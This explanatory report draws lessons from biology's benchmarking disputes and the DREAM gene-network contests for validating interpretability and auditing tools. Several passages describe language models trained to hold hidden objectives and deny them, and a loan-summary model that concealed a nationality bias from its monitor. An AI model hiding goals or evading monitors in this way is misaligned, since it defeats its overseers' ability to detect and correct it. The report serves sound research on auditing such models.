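# What biology's benchmarking disputes teach about validating interpretability tools

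## The problem of testing a method when the right answer is unknown

Benchmarking means running competing methods on the same data and scoring their output against the correct answer, or ground truth. The definition in *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics* requires a well-defined task and, typically, a correct answer fixed in advance. This is easy for a program that reads handwritten digits, because people can label the digits first. But many scientific methods exist because nobody knows the answer, which makes them hard to benchmark.

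Computational biology uses software to draw conclusions from measurements of cells and molecules. Researchers in the field found early on that methods that scored well on computer-generated data could fail on data from real cells, and they have argued about this problem for about two decades. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, now has the same problem. Researchers test its tools on networks whose workings they know, but want to use them on networks whose workings nobody knows, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The biologists' arguments are therefore relevant to what would count as good evidence for an interpretability tool.

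### What the methods try to recover

To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, a process called expression. Some genes code for proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a map of these influences. *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods* (Uzun, 2024) defines it as a set of directed interactions between pairs of genes. An arrow from gene A to gene B means that A regulates B.

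The data are a table of RNA counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. If gene B's count tends to be high in cells where gene A's is high, A may be raising B, B may be raising A, or a third gene may be raising both. Sequencing a single cell also often misses RNA that is present, so a zero can mean either that the gene is off or that the instrument failed to detect its RNA.

In a language model, the counterpart of the expression table is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Researchers use these to try to work out which components do what. A circuit is the subset of components that they claim carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example, from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink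 to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Their main technique was to replace part of a head's effect with what the same head computes on a sentence with unrelated names, then measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

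A circuit study begins with a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, but other tools allow a more open search. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An auditor might hope to find, among the labelled features, some trace of a hidden objective, a goal that the model pursues without stating it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have such secrets, such as loyalty to a particular country, and to deny them when asked. They then compared white-box methods, which use a model's internals, with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

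### Why nobody has the answer

To establish the complete regulatory network of a cell, biologists would have to switch off or overactivate every gene individually and measure what changed. Uzun calls this infeasible at present, and data on combinations of genes are even rarer. So biologists score their methods against substitutes. Some databases record where regulatory proteins bind to DNA, but biologists cannot tell from a binding site which gene the protein controls. The databases usually assign the site to a gene within thousands or tens of thousands of DNA letters, but the true target may be much further away. Another substitute is a catalogue of protein interactions, but it covers a whole species without distinguishing between tissues, and it includes many interactions unrelated to gene regulation. A method scored against these substitutes can be penalized for finding a real link that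 they lack.

In a neural network, the right answer is unknown for a different reason. Researchers can read and change any activation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this degree of access with what is possible in biology. But the activations are not labelled with their functions.

Explanations published by experts, the natural choice for an answer key, are unreliable. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. When they disabled the heads that output the remaining name, "backup" heads took over the job, so the structure they saw depended on which heads they had disabled. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a head in another small model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 samples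 of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An automated system that did not give the head that label would have lost marks under the published key, arguably unfairly.

A network's mechanisms may not have a single right explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether such explanations have an objective ground truth. It cites small networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. One team explained the algorithm these networks had learned, a second team called that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both fell short. An experiment could at least settle whether one gene regulates another, but a circuit explanation also depends on how much detail the researcher chose to describe.

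Deception is even harder to label, because the correct label depends on intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses "strategic deception" to mean a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. It discusses a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for decisions that favoured certain nationalities and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model ended up describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. This wording could reflect a plan to conceal the bias or just a habit, and the summaries alone do not show which, so anyone testing a deception detector on this model would not know whether an alarm was correct.

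### Realism against known truth

Every benchmark trades some realism for a known answer, or the reverse. *Systematic benchmarking of omics computational tools* (Mangul, Martin and colleagues, 2019), a review of 25 benchmarking studies in biology, describes the options. Biologists can use data generated entirely by a program, which gives them a complete ground truth and as much data as they need, but simulated data are always simpler than real data. They can also mix known microbes in known proportions, which uses real organisms but far fewer than a natural sample contains. Another option is to measure a real sample again with a more trusted technology, but this can be expensive. When the review appeared, the most accurate form of DNA sequencing cost about 250 times as much per read as less accurate platforms. *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao,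 Yang and Yang, 2021) stresses that a simulation's value depends on how well it reproduces the properties of experimental data.

Interpretability researchers have a similar range to choose from. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a neural network, so researchers know the circuit for certain. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that such networks are too unrealistic for calibrating a method, and offers networks trained to contain a known circuit while their weights stay close to those of ordinary networks. Full-sized language models are more realistic still. Researchers train a known behaviour or objective into them and then test whether a tool can find it.

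| Test material | In biology | In interpretability | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from nothing | Simulated expression data | Network compiled from a program | The whole answer |
| Semi-synthetic: real material plus a known effect | Real cells with an added signal | Language model with a planted behaviour | The planted part |
| Real, with a substitute key | Cells scored against a database of gene links | Circuit scored against an expert's explanation | A partial answer, perhaps wrong |
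| Real, with no key | Cells from an unstudied tissue | Model in public use | Nothing in advance |

Some checking is possible even in the last row. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) accept that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, and test what an explanation predicts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns random numbers, and stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. This confirms a claim about the input without revealing which internal computation produced the mistake.

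The term "model organism" has two meanings here. Biologists use it for a much-studied species, such as the bacterium *E. coli* or baker's yeast, whose gene networks are comparatively well mapped. Sharkey and colleagues borrow that sense when they ask which neural network should be the fruit fly of interpretability. In most recent AI work, including *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), it means a language model trained to have a known, usually undesirable, behaviour. From here on, this report uses the term in the AI sense and calls *E. coli* and yeast species.

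### Precision, recall and the cost of a miss

Suppose a cell had only five genes. That allows 20 possible arrows between them, and suppose four are real. A method ranks all 20 from most to least likely, and the real ones land in places 1, 3, 6 and 12. Precision is the share of the method's picks that are real. Recall is the share of the real links that are among its picks. Both depend on how far down the list one reads:

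| Picks taken from the top | Real links among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The AUPR is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. (Some papers write AUPRC, including the review *Machine learning methods for gene regulatory network inference*.) A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each place where a real link turns up, which here gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 0.33) / 4, or about 0.63. The AUPR is higher when real links are nearer the top of the ranking. If the four links had been in places 9 to 12, the method would still have found all of them within 12 picks, but the AUPR would be only 0.23.

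Overall accuracy would be misleading because real links are rare. A method that predicted no links would classify 16 of the 20 pairs correctly. *IAGRN*, a paper on inferring gene networks, leaves out overall accuracy for this reason. On a long list, a random order has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) close to the proportion of true links. If one pair in a hundred is a true link, an AUPR of 0.05 is poor but about five times better than chance.

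AUPR suits a biologist who will follow up the top few dozen candidates in the laboratory, but it is less suitable for an auditor. Moving the link in twelfth place down to twentieth lowers the AUPR only from 0.63 to 0.59. If that one item were a hidden objective, the audit would have failed despite the small change in score.

This matters because safety researchers are looking for alignment-relevant structure, which is anything inside a model that bears on whether it is pursuing the goals its developers intended. Examples are a hidden objective, deception, and knowledge that the model has but does not state. Often there is only one such thing to find, and a model that conceals it may behave well in every ordinary test. If a tool misses it, the clean result can become a reason to deploy the model. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that reports "no deception circuit"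 after examining 30% of a model's computations, when the circuit lies in the other 70%. They list recall first among the properties an auditing method needs. Precision still matters, since a tool that flags every model has perfect recall but is useless. However, a false alarm prompts an investigation that can correct it, while a miss prompts no such check.

### The kinds of evidence, and how biology came to study them

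When researchers don't know the right answer, they rely on several other kinds of evidence about a method. Surveys of published comparisons show how often authors rank their own method first, and how that method fares when people with no stake in the result do the comparison. Simulated gene networks test a method under conditions chosen by the simulator's author, and the DREAM contests compare scores on such networks with results on real bacteria and yeast. Fitting simulators to real data, or planting effects in real samples, makes the test more like actual use. Artificial systems with known workings let researchers check an explanation component by component. Model organisms, which are working language models with a planted behaviour, test whether a tool can find that behaviour. Null tests run a method on material with nothing to find, which exposes false findings. Comparison with a baseline,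 meaning a simple or existing method, shows whether the new method adds anything. In a blind challenge, entrants submit answers before the organisers release the ground truth, and other people score them. Orthogonal validation confirms a finding with a measurement whose errors have different causes, as when a biologist disables a gene to check a link that software inferred from expression counts.

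Biologists came to treat benchmarking as a subject of its own because methods multiplied faster than users could compare them. In 1994, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis launched CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict the shapes of proteins before the experimental structures are released (*AI for scientific discovery is a social problem*). New instruments then brought much more data and software to process it. *Benchmarking comes of age* (Robinson and Vitek, 2019) introduced a special issue of *Genome Biology* in which one article tested 74 methods for comparing sequences and another tested 69 for detecting large changes in a genome. In the same year, *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) set out rules for benchmarking, and a later review, *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell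 methods*, found 130 papers devoted solely to benchmarking on single-cell data alone. The journal *PLOS Computational Biology* had already opened a separate category for benchmarking papers. In *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place*, its editors, Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018), observed that nearly every paper with a new method claims to beat all the others, which cannot be true of all of them. They advised against including a tool that the benchmark's authors had developed alongside it, because such tools "are essentially guaranteed to perform well".

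## Surveys of published comparisons: how often authors' own methods win

Several groups have tried to measure that advantage by counting results in published papers. In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods, and found that those methods came out best in "an unreasonable majority of cases". They partly blamed the rules of journals such as *Bioinformatics* and *Nucleic Acids Research*, which require anyone who submits a new method to compare it with existing ones and so make the author "judge, jury and executioner".

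Norel and colleagues' table groups the papers by how many performance metrics they used. Most papers that reported a win used only one or two. Where authors used more than two, most methods did not rank first on all of them. An author can therefore win without publishing any false numbers, by reporting only the measures on which the method leads. Norel and colleagues think authors often do this inadvertently, though they also describe cases of hidden information and cut corners.

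None of the papers presented a method as good but not the best, and Norel and colleagues argue that such papers are worth publishing. A more drastic remedy is to have someone other than the developers score the methods, as in the DREAM contests, which Stolovitzky helped create.

The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a conference where speaker after speaker presented a program for aligning short reads, which means finding where in a genome a short piece of sequenced DNA belongs. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and an existing program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. Each speaker had a stake in coming first, but not in which rival came second.

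### The same pairs, compared again

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, used much the same reasoning to study software that cleans up data from a chip that measures methylation (a chemical tag on DNA) at about 450,000 places in the genome. Suppose a paper introduces method B and reports that it beats the older method A. Later, another team introduces method C and compares it with both. That team wants C to win but has no obvious reason to favour A or B, so its paper counts as neutral between those two. Benchmark papers that introduced no method also counted as neutral. From 27 papers, Buchka and colleagues extracted the pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one neutral paper.

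| How often the newer method won | In the paper introducing it | In later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each paper's overall ranking (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Counting every separate test within a paper (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. On overall rankings, the newer method won by 18 to 1 when its own authors ran the comparison, and by less than 2 to 1 when others did. Both columns cover the same pairs of methods, so weaker rivals cannot explain the newer methods' better record in the papers that introduced them.

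New methods won nearly two-thirds of the neutral comparisons, which is still evidence of progress, since they would have won about half if they were on average no better than old ones. Readers therefore have reason to discount claims of superiority in this literature, but not to ignore them.

How much to discount it is less certain. The 77 neutral comparisons cover only 19 pairs, so they are not independent, and Buchka and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error. They counted wins without regard to their size. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected the others to be more flattering, which could have influenced how they read ambiguous graphs. Many comparisons in this area also reward a method for reducing technical variation, a criterion that Buchka and colleagues consider of questionable relevance. Even a neutral comparison can mislead readers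 about which method is better if it uses a poor criterion.

### How a method comes to look better than it is

Some of the gap arises before publication. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) searched seven journals for articles on supervised classification (training a program to sort cases into known categories). They found 55 that compared methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 reported that it did worse than existing ones. Only a little over a third claimed that the new method was generally better, while the rest claimed similar accuracy, often with some other advantage such as speed.

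Boulesteix and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten imaginary teams that have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by chance, and the tenth gets one by adjusting the method until it wins. Readers see only two papers, both favorable. The ninth team has done nothing wrong, so the bias would remain even if every author were honest.

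The choice of datasets also matters. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took pairs of methods for the same task and tested each method with the datasets, competitors and scoring that the other's developers had used. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the datasets changed.

Two of the four, PINSPlus and NEMO, sort cancer patients into subtypes from molecular data, and their papers show how much freedom developers have in designing comparisons. Both papers drew on the same public archive, but the PINSPlus paper used 34 datasets and three competitors, while the NEMO paper used 10 datasets and nine competitors. The only competitor in both was Similarity Network Fusion. The PINSPlus paper ran it for 10 iterations and allowed at most five groups of patients, while the NEMO paper ran it for 30 iterations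 and allowed up to 15 groups. Neither choice is obviously unfair, but each could affect which method wins.

Nießl and colleagues point out that such gaps can arise without partiality. Developers may test on the kind of data they know best, and they may run their own software more skillfully than anyone else could. The experiment is also small, because it required papers with public code that still ran, and these were so hard to find that the team stopped after two for each task. Authors who share working code may be more careful than most.

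Uneven effort is harder to see in print. When a new method gives a bad result, its authors look for a bug, but Buchka and colleagues note that they may simply accept a bad result from a competing method. In *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, Boulesteix (2015) warns against comparing a new method with obsolete versions of its rivals or with good rivals on poor settings. She also describes how developers can mislead themselves through tuning. They try a variant, check its error on their test datasets, keep the change if the error falls, and repeat. The final error may be low only because the method now fits those datasets. She recommends testing on data that nobody examined until the method was finished. Even that can fail if the new data are too similar to the old, a problem that *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven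 computational biology* calls the doppelgänger effect.

### The case for neutral comparison

Boulesteix and colleagues compare the situation to a medical literature that published only small early trials of new drugs and no large later ones. They propose that researchers who introduce a new method should show that it is promising and leave the real comparison to others. They call a comparison neutral if its main purpose is to compare methods, its authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the methods, datasets and criteria rationally. Of the 12 articles in their survey that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner.

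*Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, a later study by other researchers, used the definition's three conditions to decide which benchmarks to trust when assessing the accuracy of biology software. It found that citations and choice of journal were poor guides to accuracy, so picking a popular tool from a famous journal gives a biologist little protection against the bias.

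A team with no stake in any method, however, may be expert in none of them and run them all badly. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a new method give less attention to its competitors, so even a comparison between two competitors can be unreliable. That warning applies to Buchka and colleagues' neutral figure, which comes partly from papers introducing a third method. The median comparison in the 2013 survey also used only five datasets, and performance varies so much between datasets that a different five could produce a different winner.

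### Interpretability methods on genomic models

The surveys so far mostly cover papers whose authors ran at least one rival method. In some fields, authors often do not validate their tools at all. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* reviewed papers on 153 leading tools for gene set analysis, which looks for groups of related genes that change together. Only 61 included any validation. The most common kind was an argument that the results fitted existing biological knowledge, usually made after a literature search. Confirming a prediction by experiment was among the rarest kinds.

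A similar pattern appears where biologists use interpretability methods. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that applied such methods in genomics, typically to find out which parts of a DNA sequence a neural network had relied on. Of these papers, 86% used a single method without comparing it with another or justifying the choice. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense, and only 2.81% checked it with laboratory experiments. Most showed one to three cases in which the output matched known biology, typically without disclosing how many cases the authors had examined or whether any had failed. A language model extracted these figures from the papers. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 and agreed with it 98% of the time.

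Zhou and colleagues ran their own benchmark to find out what this practice might conceal. They trained three genomic models to predict whether a given transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. Transcription factors are regulatory proteins that each bind to short, characteristic DNA sequences. The researchers then applied five interpretability methods, each of which scores the importance of every position in the sequence. One method, for example, changes each DNA letter in turn and records how much the prediction shifts.

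The methods ranked positions differently for the same predictions. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings, the closest pair of methods averaged 0.373 and the most distant pair slightly below zero. Agreement was better on the most important positions. For each pair, Zhou and colleagues took the top 20 positions from each method and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The best pair scored 0.494. They describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but it means that the two methods shared about 13 of their top 20. That is fair agreement, though every other pair scored lower.

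They also compared the scores with a database of experimentally supported binding sites. For each sequence they found the stretch with the highest total importance and measured how much of the known site it covered, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. These are the results for the model that predicted binding most accurately:

| Transcription factor | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Overlap with the known site |
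|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear site; an easy case | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Also meant as an easy case | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Very short site | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4; one method near zero |
| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in the letters G and C | Close to zero for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in A and T | Close to zero for most sequences |

Even where a method usually failed, Zhou and colleagues could find sequences on which its highest scores fell exactly on the binding site. A paper showing only two or three such sequences would look convincing.

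The near-zero results may have arisen because the interpretability methods missed what the model was using, or because the model never used the binding site. A model could predict SP1 binding fairly well from the amount of G and C in the sequence alone. A method that highlighted the general background would then describe the model correctly, even though it missed the binding site. Zhou and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by masking positions in order of importance, which should quickly lower the model's prediction if the top-ranked positions are the ones it relies on. For SP1 and TBP, masking did not lower the prediction much, whichever method supplied the ranking. They infer that none of the methods reliably found what drove the prediction. But if the model was relying on the composition of the whole sequence, there would have been no small set of decisive positions to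 find.

### What counting cannot settle

A survey can show that authors favour their own methods or report only successes, but it cannot show which method is right. When five methods give five different answers, at least four are wrong or incomplete, and the disagreement does not reveal which. Zhou and colleagues recommend applying at least three methods of different kinds and treating strong disagreement as a warning. That is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence that the methods are right. On SP1 and TBP all five methods missed the known sites, so methods can fail in the same way, and their agreement would not have revealed the failure. Zhou and colleagues also recommend comparing each method with random importance scores, fixing the criteria for success before looking at the output, and reporting results for every test case.

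We can't assume these percentages apply to language models. The incentives are similar, since Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* that the pressure to report a record score often leads researchers into bad practices short of fraud. But we can't infer the size of the bias from the incentives. Buchka and colleagues' design could measure it for language model interpretability. Researchers would collect pairs of tools compared in the paper that introduced the newer one, then look for later comparisons of the same pairs by people with no stake in either tool. Some of the comparisons this would require already exist, because researchers have re-tested sparse autoencoders against simple methods.

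## Simulated gene networks and the contests that exposed them

Independent scoring removes the authors' influence over the result, but the scores still depend on the test data. DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods) is a series of contests in which teams infer gene networks and the organisers score the results. The organisers relied heavily on simulated data because it has complete ground truth. Between 2008 and 2010 they changed the simulation and then added real data alongside it, and a method that won one year could rank much lower the next.

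### DREAM3: fifteen simulated networks

*Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) describes the 2008 round, DREAM3. The organisers took fifteen pieces from the known regulatory networks of *E. coli* and baker's yeast, so the wiring was fairly realistic. Five pieces had 10 genes, five had 50 and five had 100. The organisers then simulated each network using differential equations for how each gene responds to its regulators, and added a small Gaussian measurement error.

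Entrants received data from three kinds of simulated experiment. In one, the program disturbed the cell and recorded every gene's level as the cell settled. In the others, it halved the level of a single gene (a knock-down) or set it to zero (a knock-out) and recorded the rest. The organisers supplied a knock-down and a knock-out for every gene, which is far more than biologists usually have.

Each team returned a list of possible links, ranked by confidence. The organisers compared each list's AUPR and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) with those of 100,000 random lists. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a random order scores about 0.5.

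On the 10-gene networks, 26 of the 29 teams had an AUROC that was not significantly better than chance. The same was true of 14 of 27 teams on the 50-gene networks and 8 of 22 on the 100-gene networks. The 10-gene results probably exaggerate the failure, because ten genes allow only 90 possible links, so a random list can score well by luck and a decent method is hard to distinguish from chance. But more than a third of the teams still failed on the 100-gene networks, where luck matters much less.

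Prill and colleagues thought some of the failing teams had probably used methods that other researchers had published and confirmed by experiment. To check, they ran a well-respected algorithm, which they chose not to name, and it did no better than chance. The signal it needed was almost absent from the data. In the simulation, deleting a gene strongly changed its direct targets but had little effect further down the chain, which left little to find for any method that looks for genes whose levels rise and fall together across many conditions. Some real data contain such correlations, so a simulated benchmark can make a useful method look worthless as well as make a weak one look good.

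### A simple rule that matched the winner

A team from Yale University won at all three network sizes, mainly because it had correctly assumed how the simulator produced measurement error and had judged every change in a gene's expression against that gene's usual variation. The team had also modelled how expression changes over time, but Prill and colleagues concluded that this probably mattered little.

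The organisers reached this conclusion by trying a much simpler method that used the same idea. For each pair of genes A and B, they calculated

z = (B's level when A is deleted − B's mean level) / B's standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the strains, normal and mutant. They then ranked the possible links by the size of z, ignoring its sign.

Suppose that in a 100-gene network, gene B has a mean level of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. In the strain without gene A, B's level is 0.20, so z = (0.20 − 0.50) / 0.10 = −3. In the strain without gene C, B's level is 0.45, so z = −0.5. The link from A to B therefore goes near the top of the list, and the link from C to B goes much lower. Another gene, D, also falls 0.30 below its mean when A is missing, but D often varies that much. Its standard deviation is 0.30, so its z is only −1.

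This rule would have come second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks. Its only assumption about gene regulation is that deleting a direct regulator has a large effect. Prill and colleagues did not recommend it for general use. They thought its success suggested that the contest had rewarded teams for studying the peculiarities of the data, and concluded that DREAM identifies the best teams on a particular challenge rather than the best algorithms.

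The ten best teams all missed some of the same real links, which tended to lead to genes with many regulators. If either of two regulators can keep a gene switched on, deleting one changes little. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem in GPT-2 small when they disabled the main heads and backup heads took over.

Many teams also made the same false predictions. They often predicted a direct link from A to C when A regulated B and B regulated C, or a link between B and C when A regulated both. In one 100-gene network, these two patterns accounted for 51 of the 98 false links that teams predicted most often, but only about a tenth of the other links absent from the network.

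The contest also cast doubt on the common practice of validating a method by testing its top few predictions in the laboratory. On one of the 100-gene networks, the winner's first few predictions were wrong, but its precision then rose to about 0.7 and stayed there far down the list. The runner-up's first few predictions were all correct, but its precision then fell sharply. A biologist who wanted a handful of good leads should have preferred the runner-up. But a biologist who judged the two methods by testing the top ten predictions from each would have been wrong about which team had reconstructed more of the network.

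### DREAM4: different noise, different winner

Teams that had done well in DREAM2 did not do well in DREAM3 the following year. Different people had generated the data for the two contests. The DREAM2 networks contained more than a few feedback loops, while the DREAM3 networks had none, and only the DREAM3 data had added Gaussian noise.

A year later, the Yale team's method fell to seventh in DREAM4, according to Sławek and Arodź (2013) in *ENNET*. They link the fall to the method's strong assumption that noise was Gaussian, since the organisers no longer used Gaussian noise.

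The change in noise may not be the whole explanation, because the simple z-score held up better. Passemiers, Moreau and Raimondi (2022), in *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks*, ran it on the 100-gene DREAM4 networks and got an overall score of 64.3, close to the 64.7 that Sławek and Arodź list for the third-placed team. Rivals had also had a year to learn from the DREAM3 results.

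However, the z-score lost its dominance on DREAM4. Passemiers and colleagues had developed PORTIA, a more elaborate method that itself uses z-scores. On DREAM3, PORTIA barely outscored z-scores alone, 144.0 to 142.9 overall, but on DREAM4 it led by 93.3 to 64.3.

Their DREAM3 results also include GENIE3, a method that uses many decision trees to predict each gene's level from the levels of possible regulators, and ranks the regulators by how much they improve the prediction. GENIE3 won the part of DREAM4 that offered no knock-out data, and then came first overall in DREAM5. On the five 100-gene networks of DREAM3, its AUPR ranged from 0.014 to 0.060, while the z-score's ranged from 0.445 to 0.854. A biologist who chose a method from the DREAM3 data alone would have rejected GENIE3.

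### DREAM5: simulated and real data side by side

For the 2010 round, *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) compared 35 methods, 29 from entrants and six existing ones. Entrants received four tables of expression data with the gene names hidden. Three contained real measurements from *E. coli*, baker's yeast and the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The fourth was simulated from a copy of the known *E. coli* network with 10% random links added. Haury, Mordelet and colleagues, who entered the contest, recall in *TIGRESS* (2012) that the organisers revealed which table was simulated only after submissions closed.

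The organisers scored the *E. coli* predictions against a database of experimentally confirmed links, and the yeast predictions against links with both strong evidence of binding and a binding site conserved between species. They could not score the predictions for *S. aureus* this way because too few of its links were known.

These are the AUPR scores for several methods. The ENNET scores come from Sławek and Arodź, who developed ENNET after the contest, and the rest come from Haury and colleagues.

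| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 (first overall) | 0.291 | 0.093 | 0.021 |
| ANOVerence (second) | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| TIGRESS, as entered (third) | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| TIGRESS, tuned later on the simulated data | 0.320 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| CLR (an older method) | 0.255 | 0.075 | 0.021 |
| ARACNE (an older method) | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| ENNET (2013) | 0.432 | 0.069 | 0.021 |

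Every method did much better on the simulated data, and the ranking changed too. Among the methods run at the time, TIGRESS was the best on simulated data and tied for last on *E. coli*. ANOVerence was fourth on simulated data and first on *E. coli*. So the simulation exaggerated how well the methods would work and was a poor guide to which one to choose.

Haury and colleagues then showed that tuning a method on simulated data can fail to improve it on real data. They tried many settings on the simulated network, and the best ones raised the AUPR there from 0.301 to 0.320. The same settings slightly lowered the score on *E. coli* and did not improve it on yeast. The most important setting was the number of regulators that TIGRESS selects for each gene in each run. Two was best on the simulated data, but 100 worked much better on the real data.

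This mismatch may have more to do with size than with realism. The two real data sets had about 330 candidate regulators each, and the simulated one had 195. Haury and colleagues also tested a smaller set of real *E. coli* data, with 180 regulators, and a small number was again better there. A simulation with about as many regulators as the larger real data sets might have led them to better settings.

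ENNET illustrates a different problem, how to combine simulated and real results. Sławek and Arodź reported higher accuracy than the contest's winners, and ENNET did have the higher official overall score, over 300 compared with about 40 for GENIE3. But the overall score averages statistical significance across the three networks, and ENNET's result on the simulated network was so significant that it dominated the average. On *E. coli*, ENNET had a lower AUPR than GENIE3. Passemiers and colleagues also noticed this discrepancy when they re-ran ENNET, and attributed it to the way the scoring formula extrapolates to extremely small probabilities.

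Scores for rival methods also depended on who reported them. On the same simulated data, Haury and colleagues report an AUPR of 0.187 for ARACNE, Passemiers and colleagues report 0.174, and Sławek and Arodź report 0.099.

### The consensus of all the teams

Marbach and colleagues also combined the teams' predictions by averaging the rank that each possible link received. Among the 35 methods, this consensus would have come first on the simulated data, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. No individual method was as consistent. Random combinations of 20 methods ranked first or second in 98% of cases. Combinations of different kinds of method beat combinations of similar ones, and the consensus still performed well when up to about a fifth of the methods were poor.

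A consensus is useful when nobody knows which method will suit a new data set, but it can only cancel out errors that the methods do not share. Its sixth place on yeast is not very reassuring, because every method did badly there.

Next, they tested some of the consensus predictions in the laboratory. They kept the top 1,688 links for *E. coli*, a cutoff at which about half of the predictions matched links in the database. The other half were either errors or real links that nobody had yet recorded. From these they selected five regulators and tested 53 of their predicted targets.

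For each regulator, the researchers used a chemical known to activate it, such as copper sulphate for cueR. They measured how strongly the predicted target responded to the chemical in normal bacteria and in bacteria without the regulator. If the regulator controls the target, the response should disappear when the regulator is missing. They counted a prediction as supported if the response in normal bacteria was more than 1.8 times the response in the others.

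By this test, 23 of the 53 predictions (43%) had support, but the results differed greatly between regulators. For purR, which controls part of the process that makes DNA's building blocks, 10 of 12 predictions passed. For rhaR, which controls the digestion of the sugar rhamnose, none did. Marbach and colleagues point out that purR's process is active under many conditions, so the expression data contained plenty of information about it, while none of the original experiments had specifically tested rhamnose digestion. But none had specifically tested copper either, and four of the seven predictions for cueR, which responds to copper, passed. The overall precision of about 43% is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the predictions for a particular regulator.

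### Do incomplete answer keys explain the gap?

The official scoring would have counted all 53 of those predictions as errors. Sławek and Arodź name such missing links as one reason for the poor scores on real data, and we can use the laboratory test to make a rough estimate of their effect. If 43% of the unrecorded half of the *E. coli* list is real, the list's true precision is about 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.43, or 72%, instead of 50%. The estimate is rough because the five regulators tested may not represent the rest.

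Missing links might explain most of the difference between GENIE3's scores on simulated data and *E. coli*. If the database held only a random third of the real links, a method's measured precision would be about a third of its true precision, while its measured recall would stay about the same. Its AUPR would therefore fall to about a third, roughly matching the drop from 0.291 to 0.093. However, *E. coli* has the best-known regulatory network of any free-living organism, so a database that incomplete would be surprising.

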